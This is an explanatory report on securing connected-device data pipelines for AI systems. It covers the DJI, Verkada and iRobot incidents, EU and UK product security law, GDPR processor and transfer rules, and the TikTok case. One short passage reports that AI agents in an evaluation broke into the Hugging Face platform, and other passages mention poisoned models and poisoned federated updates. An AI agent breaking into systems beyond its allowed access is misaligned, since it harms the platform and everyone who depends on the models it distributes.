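In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, adds that he could see where the devices were.

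This was a failure of authorisation in the cloud. Azdoufal's token was genuine, and he did not have to hack the servers. According to TechSpot, DJI says its devices encrypt their communications, but encryption protects against interception, and here the server was sending the data to the wrong person.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the fault on its own in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. DJI attributes the activity it saw mainly to researchers' testing and found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Its first fix was incomplete, but Keller reports that a second patch closed the gap by 11 February. Customers did not have to do anything, because the fault was in the cloud and DJI could repair it for everyone at once. A flaw in the vacuums themselves could have remained in thousands of homes.

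DJI also says the Romo has certificates under two European security standards for connected devices, ETSI EN 303 645 and EN 18031. It gives no dates for the certificates, so they may be newer than the flaw. Both standards deal mainly with the device, so an AI developer that buys data from certified devices should still ask who tested the servers.

### Verkada: a person and the cloud service failed

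Verkada, a Californian company, sells security cameras that customers can watch through its cloud service. National Law Review's *Camera Company Will Pay $2.95 Million to Settle Security Claims* (2024) describes a "people analytics" tool that lets customers search the images by face. Thomson (2024), in *Security biz Verkada to pay $3M penalty*, reports that activists got in using an administrator's username and password that someone had left online.

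Fredly (2024) reports that in 2021 hackers accessed footage from more than 150,000 cameras. Some of the cameras were in elementary schools, psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, according to Commissioner Melissa Holyoak's concurring statement (2024). The law firm Hunton notes that the FTC alleged at least two breaches between December 2020 and March 2021.

Someone exposed the login by mistake, and the damage was so great because Verkada's cloud service let one login open so many customers' cameras. Nothing suggests the cameras themselves malfunctioned. The FTC's charges covered information Verkada collected through the cameras and data on its cloud platform, Command.

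In August 2024 Verkada agreed to a settlement with the FTC that required a comprehensive security programme and a payment of $2.95 million. The payment was a penalty for marketing emails that allegedly broke the American law on spam, though many headlines linked it to the security programme. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice under Section 5, so Verkada paid no penalty for the security failings themselves. Fredly reports that the company rejected the allegations.

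### iRobot: people failed

In 2020 iRobot, which makes Roomba robot vacuums, collected images from test versions of its J7 series in people's homes to train its AI. It sent them to Scale AI, which pays workers around the world to label data. Labelling workers in Venezuela shared some of the images in private groups on Facebook and Discord. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports that MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of them. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another a young child.

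The robots had taken and sent the pictures as iRobot intended, but workers leaked them. iRobot confirmed that the workers had broken a non-disclosure agreement, according to Slashdot's *Intimate Photos By Roomba Vacuums Leaked Online*. The company stopped working with Scale AI. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the testers were not ordinary customers and had agreed to the data collection. PC Gamer's *Roomba testers found sensitive images uploaded to social media* calls this reply throwing them under the bus. Nearly a dozen testers told MIT Technology Review (2023) that they felt misled. One had expected to help improve the robot's AI but did not know that contractors would see everything its camera captured.

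iRobot shares the blame with the workers. HotHardware reports that the company sent Scale AI more than two million images, and at that volume someone was likely to break the rules eventually. iRobot could have deleted pictures taken in bathrooms, or blurred the people in them, before any worker saw them. Faces are of little use in training a vacuum to avoid furniture. The labelling also took place abroad, which raises a separate legal question about data transfers.

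In all three cases the harm was a loss of confidentiality, and none began with an attacker taking over a device in someone's home. The cases, like the ICO's fines, suggest that basic access controls should be fixed first. But leaked pictures are much easier to notice than false readings, so these cases are weak evidence of how often false readings occur.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

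The Act treats a maker's cloud service as part of the product if the maker is responsible for the service's design and the product could not perform one of its functions without the service. This would normally include the servers behind a robot vacuum's app, so a maker that secured the vacuum but left the servers badly protected would not meet its duties.

From December 2027, products must have secure default settings and access controls, protect data, for example with encryption, and collect only the data they need for their intended purpose. Automatic security updates, where applicable, must be on by default, though users can opt out. Makers must fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers when support will end.

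Products on the market before that date have to meet these requirements only if the maker later modifies them substantially. A wellness wearable sold in 2026 could therefore stay in use for a decade without having to comply.

The reporting duty has no such exception for older products. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points to European Commission guidance from July 2026 under which the duty continues after support ends. Makers don't have to search their old products for problems, but they must report the ones they become aware of.

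Makers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that a malicious actor is known to have exploited. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and a final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

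A single online platform passes each report to the national cybersecurity response teams concerned and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the maker's main location usually determines which national team receives the report first. These reports do not replace notification under the GDPR, which goes to a different authority and depends on the risk to people.

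The DJI flaw arose before the duty applied, but it shows how the two triggers differ. If, as DJI says, no malicious actor exploited the flaw, it would not count as an "actively exploited vulnerability". But an incident is severe if it could harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data, and a stranger had access to live video from people's homes. DJI would probably have had to report that as a severe incident.

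### Radio equipment rules and the UK's product security law

The EU's radio equipment rules have included security requirements since 1 August 2025. Wireless products that can connect to the internet must not harm networks and must include safeguards for any personal data they handle. Wearables that handle personal data need those safeguards even if they can't connect to the internet. Internet-connected products that let users transfer money also need protection against fraud. Makers can use EN 18031, one of the standards under which DJI certified its vacuum, to show that they comply.

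The UK's law is narrower. The government's guidance, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, lists three security requirements that have applied to consumer products since 29 April 2024. Makers must not use universal default or easily guessable passwords, and they must publish a way to report security problems and the minimum period they will provide security updates for. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that each password must be unique to the product or set by the user, and must not come from a simple counter, so "monitor00001" is not allowed. The law doesn't say how long the update period must be, so a maker can comply with a short one.

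| Rules | Start | Medical heart monitor | Wireless wellness wearable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Excluded | Covered |
| EU radio equipment security rules | 1 August 2025 | Excluded | Covered if it handles personal data, even without an internet connection |
| UK product security law | 29 April 2024 | Excluded | Covered if sold to UK consumers |

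All three sets of rules leave out medical devices, so a sleep tracker can face more specific security rules than a monitor that warns of a dangerous heart rhythm. The European Commission reasoned that medical device law already protected these devices well enough. Citeline's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Should Include Medtech, Says Data Protection Watchdog* reports that the industry welcomed the exclusion, while the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted medical devices included.

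The Commission has a point, because the EU's medical device regulation requires software to follow the state of the art, including in information security, and two overlapping sets of tests could delay useful products. But the regulation has no requirement as concrete as a five-year minimum for security updates. The heart-monitor company would do well to adopt the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements voluntarily, especially since a wellness version would have to meet them anyway.

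### What these rules leave to whoever runs the AI system

None of these rules requires anyone to check that a reading is true. The Cyber Resilience Act protects data against changes "not authorised by the user", which covers an intruder who edits a trace but would not cover a wearer who straps the device to a fitter friend to get cheaper insurance. The Act would also have done little for iRobot's testers, because its duties concern the security of products on the market, while the leak involved test robots and what people did with the images afterwards. The organisation that runs the AI system remains responsible for checking readings, choosing which ones to train on and controlling who sees them.

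That organisation also has to decide what to do with devices that no longer get updates. Disconnecting an old heart monitor removes a security risk but may leave a patient without any warning. The organisation could keep analysing the monitor's readings but exclude them from training, and replace the monitors of the patients at greatest risk first. The controller's security duty under Article 32 of the GDPR continues even if the maker no longer has to issue fixes.

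The heart-monitor company makes its own devices, so it will hear about their flaws, but a company that runs AI on another maker's devices may not. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers must report flaws to the authorities and inform affected "users", a term the Act does not define. The term clearly covers the person wearing the device, but it is less certain whether it covers a company that only receives the data. Such a company should have a contract that requires the maker to warn it within a day or two. Otherwise it could spend weeks training on readings that the maker already knows are unreliable.

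### Processing data on the device

A manufacturer can send less data to the cloud by running the model on the device. A heart monitor that takes 250 two-byte measurements a second would send about 43 megabytes a day. If it analysed the trace itself and sent only ten 30-second extracts that looked suspicious, it would send 0.15 megabytes, almost 300 times less. A thief who got into the cloud service would find far less to steal, and the monitor could still sound an alarm if the internet connection failed.

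On-device processing helps only if the raw data stays on the device. A robot vacuum that recognises furniture without the cloud still exposes its owner if the app can switch on the camera remotely and the server gives an unauthorised person access.

The company would also have 40,000 copies of its model to protect instead of a few, and anyone who bought a monitor could try to extract patients' data from its copy. Each monitor would need a secure way to receive new versions of the model, and an attacker who took control of that process could corrupt every copy. If the model needs the patient's notes, the device would have to store them too, and a burglar could take them.

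Investigating a poisoned model becomes harder too. When the company discovered its altered labels in June, it could run a clean model on three months of stored traces to find the missed warnings. If the monitors had sent only the extracts that the poisoned model flagged as suspicious, the company would never have received the missed rhythms. It would also have had fewer readings to compare across devices and fewer examples for training. Federated learning could replace some of those examples, but it carries a risk of poisoned updates.

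For a camera or microphone in a home, processing on the device is usually better because the raw recordings are very intrusive and the maker rarely needs them. The choice is harder for a heart monitor because a missed rhythm can kill. The company could run the fixed rule for long pauses on the monitor, keep the full model on its servers, and delete ordinary traces from the cloud after a few months. It would then hold less data than it does now, but enough to identify the patients harmed by a faulty model.

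## Pipelines that cross company networks and national borders

A reading from a heart monitor may pass through a cloud host, a labelling contractor and the contractor's suppliers before it is used to train a model, and some of these businesses may be in other countries. As the controller, the heart-monitor company has to choose them carefully, control what they do with the data, and check whether it can legally send them the data.

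### What Article 28 of the GDPR requires

A controller may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate protection, so the company has to check the labelling contractor before sending it any traces. The two must then sign a contract that obliges the contractor to:

- follow the company's documented instructions, including any about sending data abroad
- bind its reviewers to confidentiality and meet the security duty in Article 32
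- help the company answer patients' requests and deal with breaches
- delete or return the traces when the work ends
- provide the information the company needs to check all this, and allow audits and inspections

A sub-processor is a business that a processor hires to do part of the work. Suppose the contractor rents its labelling software from another firm, which stores the traces. The contractor needs the company's written permission to use this sub-processor. The company can approve that one firm or give a general permission. Under a general permission, the contractor must tell the company about any change so that the company can object. The contractor must also impose the same data protection duties on the software firm, and it stays fully liable to the company if the software firm fails to meet them.

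In October 2024 the EDPB concluded that controllers should have the identity of every sub-processor readily available, however long the chain. An AI company with five processors that each use six sub-processors needs another 30 names, plus those of any sub-processors the 30 hire.

The right to audit a supplier does little for a company that never uses it. A small contractor will probably let a big customer inspect its offices, but a large cloud provider is more likely to offer an outside auditor's report. That report is a reasonable substitute if it covers the services the company rents.

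### Who answers when the labelling contractor is breached

Suppose an intruder uses a reviewer's stolen password to log in to the rented labelling software and copies 5,000 patients' traces. The software firm finds out first and tells the contractor, which tells the heart-monitor company, which has to notify the authority and perhaps the patients. If the software firm and the contractor each wait two days to be sure, four days pass before the company's 72-hour notification period begins. The contract should therefore set a short deadline, such as 24 hours, and require the software firm to alert the company directly.

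Patients can claim compensation from a processor as well as from the company, but only if the processor broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or went against the company's lawful instructions. Each business responsible for the damage is liable for all of it, so patients don't have to work out who was most at fault. Whoever pays can then recover the others' shares. If 2,000 patients receive €500 each, the total is €1 million. A company that pays it all and shows that the processor was 70% responsible could recover €700,000, provided the processor has the money.

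Regulators can fine the company as well as the contractor. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app (C-683/21), the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, if the controller was at least negligent. The controller cannot be fined if the processor acted for its own purposes, or in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to. The heart-monitor company could use that defence if the contractor secretly built its own product from the traces, but it would have a much weaker case if the contractor had poor login security that the company never checked.

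### Advanced, a processor that the ICO fined

Advanced supplies software to the NHS and other British healthcare providers. In August 2022 hackers got into its health and care subsidiary through a customer account that had no multi-factor authentication. The ICO's *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025) reports that the breach put 79,404 people's information at risk and led to a £3.07 million fine. The data included details of how to enter the homes of 890 people receiving care, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office issued final decision to fine GBP 3.07 million*.

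This was the first time the ICO had fined a processor, as Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider* explains. Advanced's customers were controllers with their own security duties, but this did not reduce Advanced's responsibility. The ICO also gave little weight to Advanced's argument that customers were reluctant to accept multi-factor authentication. The labelling contractor therefore couldn't excuse a weak login by pointing out that the heart-monitor company never asked for a stronger one.

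Multi-factor authentication protected 95% of Advanced's records, but the hackers got in through a single account that lacked it. The ICO also found no evidence that Advanced had scanned regularly for vulnerabilities or patched a well-known flaw on the affected server. The ICO first proposed a fine of more than £6 million, and Advanced agreed not to appeal as part of the final settlement.

The theft of data directly affected 16 of Advanced's customers, but the shutdown of products to contain the attack affected 658. A company that depends on one supplier should plan for losing the service even if its own data is safe. The risk of an outage is another reason for the heart-monitor company to run the fixed rule for long pauses on the monitor itself.

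### Breaches that spread through a shared supplier

In August 2025, hackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites. The tokens allowed Drift to read its customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database, so the hackers could read them too, without having to trick the AI model or find a flaw in Salesforce. Google's threat intelligence team estimated that the attack may have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

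A supplier's token is easy to forget because no person logs in with it. If the heart-monitor company hires an outside AI service to summarise patients' notes, it should give the service a token that opens one patient's notes at a time and expires soon afterwards. If the token opened the whole retrieval store, the store's security would depend as much on the service as on the company.

Platforms that distribute models are also shared suppliers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into one of them, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part. After such a break-in, a company should check its downloads against fingerprints that the model's publisher has posted outside the platform.

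Joint guidance on AI supply chains from cyber security agencies in eight countries sorts the risks into data, models, software, hardware and outside services. These categories would help the heart-monitor company find gaps, because its Article 28 contracts cover only the businesses that handle patients' data for it. The contracts leave out the publisher of the model the company downloaded, the volunteers who maintain its programming libraries, and the maker of the chips in its rented servers.

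### Why remote access counts as a transfer

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, or EEA (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It does not define "transfer", but under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer takes place when a controller or processor covered by the GDPR sends personal data, or makes it available, to a separate controller or processor in a country outside the EEA.

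Remote access counts as making data available. If a contractor's reviewer abroad opens a trace stored in Frankfurt, the server sends the trace to the reviewer's computer, even if only for display. Without this rule, a company could avoid the restrictions by keeping its servers in Frankfurt and having all the work done abroad.

A transfer requires the recipient to be a separate organisation. If an engineer at an Indian subsidiary opens a trace, that is a transfer, but it is not one if the company's own engineer opens it during a business trip to India. The company's security duty applies in both cases, and the danger to the patient may be the same, since a thief could steal either laptop.

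### Adequacy decisions, standard clauses and Schrems II

The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) listed Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the countries with one. The heart-monitor company could send traces to a contractor in Japan without further transfer safeguards, though it would still need an Article 28 contract.

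For most other countries, companies use standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms written by the Commission. They require the recipient to protect the data and let the people the data is about enforce many of the terms. But a contract between two companies does not bind a government, so if local law lets the police or an intelligence service demand the traces, the contractor may have to hand them over despite the contract.

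In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, named after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice upheld the clauses but required the sender to verify that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. If the clauses are not enough, the sender must add safeguards, and if those also fail, stop the transfer.

The heart-monitor company would start by listing everyone abroad who can access the traces. For each country without an adequacy decision, it would sign the clauses, study the local law and how the authorities use it, and decide what safeguards to add. It would have to repeat these steps when the law changed. The GDPR also has exceptions, such as a person's explicit consent, but the EDPB interprets them narrowly, so they are a poor basis for routine labelling.

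### The TikTok decision

The Data Protection Commission (2025) decided a case about staff of ByteDance group companies in China who had remote access to data about TikTok's EEA users, stored on servers in Singapore and the United States. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), this was the first enforcement action over transfers to China and the first about remote access rather than storage.

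TikTok had signed standard clauses and added security measures. It accepted that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, fell short of EU standards, but argued that the Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand data stored outside China. The regulator answered that the data was being processed on computers in China whenever staff there used it, and that TikTok had not properly assessed what Chinese law and practice meant for that processing. It fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and another €45 million because the company had not named China or mentioned remote access in its 2021 privacy policy.

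Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it stored no data about these users in China. In April 2025 it admitted finding some there, and the regulator opened a second inquiry that July. A company that relies on remote access should therefore look for stray copies in places such as caches, crash reports and test folders.

The regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers, but the courts paused that order. TikTok argued in *2025 IEHC 619* (2025) that complying would cost billions of euros, most of which it could not recover if it won its appeal. The regulator argued that continuing the transfers would put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk. The High Court sided with TikTok in November 2025, finding the risk to users limited and temporary, and RTÉ reports that the Supreme Court later agreed.

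The High Court decided the main appeal on 3 June 2026, in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2026), and upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. The main dispute was over what a company has to show (Arthur Cox, *The TikTok Decision*, 2026). TikTok argued that a company only had to satisfy itself that the data was protected. The court held that the assessment must be adequate and demonstrate the protection. The regulator did not have to do its own study of Chinese law, because a gap in TikTok's assessment was enough.

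However, the regulator had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions. It had also failed to explain why the company's newer privacy measures made no difference to the orders it chose. The court cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them. Halpin reports in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* that at the end of June the regulator was still deciding what to do and the court was dealing with the fines in a separate judgment. TikTok says that the Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data and that it has never given them any.

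That is relevant to how much harm the transfers did, but it does not show that the data was protected. Critics could fairly object that a regulator can now win without proving that any user was in danger. The rule will also be hard on small companies, which can't easily pay for expert opinions on foreign law. But the company chooses the country and knows what it sends there, so it can investigate more easily than its users can. The Court of Justice put the burden of proof on controllers in the Bulgarian hacking case too.

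### The challenges to the EU-US framework

The Commission's adequacy decision for the United States covers only organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and promise to follow its rules. More than 3,700 were taking part in November 2026. If the heart-monitor company's cloud host is American, this framework may make the arrangement lawful.

The Court of Justice struck down the two predecessors of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework in 2015 and 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the court found US surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, wants the court to strike down the current framework too. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month.

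The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out Latombe's four grounds of appeal. He argues that the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that reviews complaints about surveillance, lacks proper safeguards for its judges' independence and that no law established it. He also objects that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent authority, and that the president can secretly update the permitted purposes. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026.

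A newer problem arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. Schrems's organisation, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework has collapsed, because the Commission's decision relies on an independent FTC 259 times. The EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework in July. Duball reports that officials on both sides remain confident, arguing that the FTC can still enforce the promises and that the ruling affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

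A company's options after any future annulment would depend on the reason for it. If the framework were annulled because of the FTC, the company could probably switch to standard clauses, which rely on other institutions for enforcement. An annulment over surveillance would put the clauses at risk too, because the same American agencies could reach the same data. The heart-monitor company should sign standard clauses with its host now, and work out which data it could move to a European host or encrypt so that the American one can't read it.

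### Where encryption stops helping

Encryption protects a trace on its way to another country, and it protects a stored backup if the key stays in the EU. But a model can't normally analyse an encrypted trace, and a reviewer can't label one. Somebody has to decrypt it first, which makes it readable in the country where the work is done.

| Work done abroad | Who can read the data | Does encryption keep it from the provider and its government? |
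|---|---|---|
| Storing a backup | Only the company, which keeps the key in the EU | Yes, if the encryption is strong |
| Running the model on live readings | The provider's server, while it works | Not by itself |
| Labelling traces | The reviewer | No |

After *Schrems II*, the EDPB advised that it could not envisage an effective technical safeguard for the last two situations if the provider needs readable data and local authorities' powers exceed what EU law would accept. Protected processors or calculations on encrypted data may eventually solve the problem for the server, but not for labelling, because a person has to look at the trace.

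### Labelling abroad

The heart-monitor company can still reduce what the reviewers learn. A reviewer checking only whether a rhythm is irregular doesn't need the patient's name, address or device serial number. The company could send 30-second extracts, each under a new random code even when the patient is the same, and keep in the EU the list that links codes to patients. The EDPB accepts this kind of coding as an effective safeguard if only the sender holds the linking information and the foreign authorities couldn't identify anyone by other means.

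That second condition is harder to meet. A person's heart trace is fairly distinctive, so someone who already had one of a patient's traces might be able to match it to another. Patients with very rare rhythms are even easier to identify. The company could use its previous model to find the unusual traces and have them labelled at home. If 200,000 labels cost €0.50 each abroad and €1.50 each at home, labelling everything at home would cost €300,000 instead of €100,000. Labelling only the most unusual 10% at home would cost €120,000 in total. The company's own staff would also then label the rare rhythms that an attacker would most want to mislabel.

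Coding works much less well for pictures like those that iRobot's labelling workers leaked, because replacing a file name with a random code doesn't hide a face. If a company can't blur or delete the people in home video before labelling, it should keep the labelling in a country where it can supervise the reviewers and rely on the law.

Some companies let foreign reviewers see data only through a remote desktop that blocks downloads. This is a good security measure because it makes copying thousands of files much harder. But remote access is still a transfer of the data, and a reviewer can photograph the screen.

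### The US rule on bulk data

The United States has no general restriction on sending personal data abroad, but since April 2025 a Department of Justice rule has limited access to bulk sensitive data by six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Health data counts as bulk if it covers more than 10,000 people in the US within 12 months, while the threshold for human genomic data is 100 people.

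The rule bans American businesses from selling or licensing such data to these countries or to people and companies linked to them. Businesses may still hire a supplier or employee there if they follow security requirements set by the government's cyber security agency. These include limiting access and using methods such as masking or encryption so that the supplier can't see identifiable data.

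Suppose the heart-monitor company's US subsidiary has 15,000 customers and wants a Chinese firm to label their traces. That number is above the threshold, so the subsidiary could go ahead only by meeting the security requirements. Removing the names would not exempt it, because the rule covers even anonymised or encrypted data. If the subsidiary had 8,000 customers, the rule would not restrict the same contract.

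EU law has no such threshold, so its restrictions apply even to a single patient's trace. The Commission and companies have to judge how well a country's law protects people, whereas the American rule names countries that the government considers a threat to national security. A transfer to a contractor in India could therefore need a long legal assessment if the data comes from Europe, but none under the American rule.

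### Exporting a model instead of its data

A company might avoid these restrictions by training a model at home and sending only the model abroad. OVIC, the regulator in Victoria, says in its guidance that a model trained on personal information does not necessarily contain any. If it doesn't, OVIC says, an organisation may be able to transfer it outside the state without restrictions.

Under the GDPR, it is unsettled whether model weights contain personal data. If they do, sending them to a hospital in another country is probably a transfer of every record that someone could extract. The American rule focuses on the recipient. In one of its examples, a chatbot can reproduce the bulk personal data used to train it, and a business that knowingly licenses the chatbot to people covered by the rule can be breaking the ban on selling data.

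Exporting a model is still usually better for patients than exporting their records. A hospital abroad can use the model to detect irregular rhythms without receiving 200,000 traces. The heart-monitor company should repeat its extraction tests on the exact version it plans to send, and check what other data is in the package. Including the retrieval store, the logs or a folder of test traces would make the export an ordinary transfer of patient data, even if the weights were anonymous.

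The company can't take the model back. If researchers find a better extraction method in 2028, the hospital will still have the 2026 weights. A contract can require the hospital to delete old versions, but the company would struggle to check whether it did. For the most sensitive data, the company could keep the model in the EU and let the hospital send in its own readings for analysis. Those readings would cross a border instead, and the hospital's local law might restrict that.

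### Whether keeping data in one country makes it safer

Data localisation means keeping data, and sometimes all the work on it, inside one country or region. Its advantages are that the company deals with fewer legal systems, its regulator can inspect the premises, and a court can order a local contractor to return the data. It is also harder for a foreign government to demand data that none of its companies or residents can reach. After the TikTok case, a business that allows no access from outside the EEA can avoid an expensive assessment of another country's intelligence laws.

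Who can access data depends on who runs and owns the server as well as where it is. TikTok's servers were outside China, but its affiliates' staff in China could read the data. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, providers subject to US jurisdiction can be required to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. Renting a server in Frankfurt from an American company therefore doesn't remove the legal risk unless the customer alone holds the encryption keys, which isn't practical for data that the server has to analyse.

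Localisation also does little to stop ordinary hackers. Advanced was a British company serving British customers, and it lost their data through an account without multi-factor authentication. A local provider with a small security team may be easier to break into than a large foreign one. Keeping every copy in one country can also reduce availability, because a flood, power failure or war could affect them all. A rule against sharing logs across borders could keep security teams from noticing that the same intruder is attacking several offices.

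People also disagree about localisation because they worry about different governments. A European patient may reasonably trust a local court more than a foreign intelligence agency, but a dissident whose government requires local storage may be safer if the data is abroad.

The heart-monitor company has good reason to keep the full traces and patients' names in the EEA, mainly because it has little need to send them elsewhere. It can spread its backups over two or three EEA countries. But it should not choose a European host with poor access controls over a well-run one in Japan just because the European host is closer.
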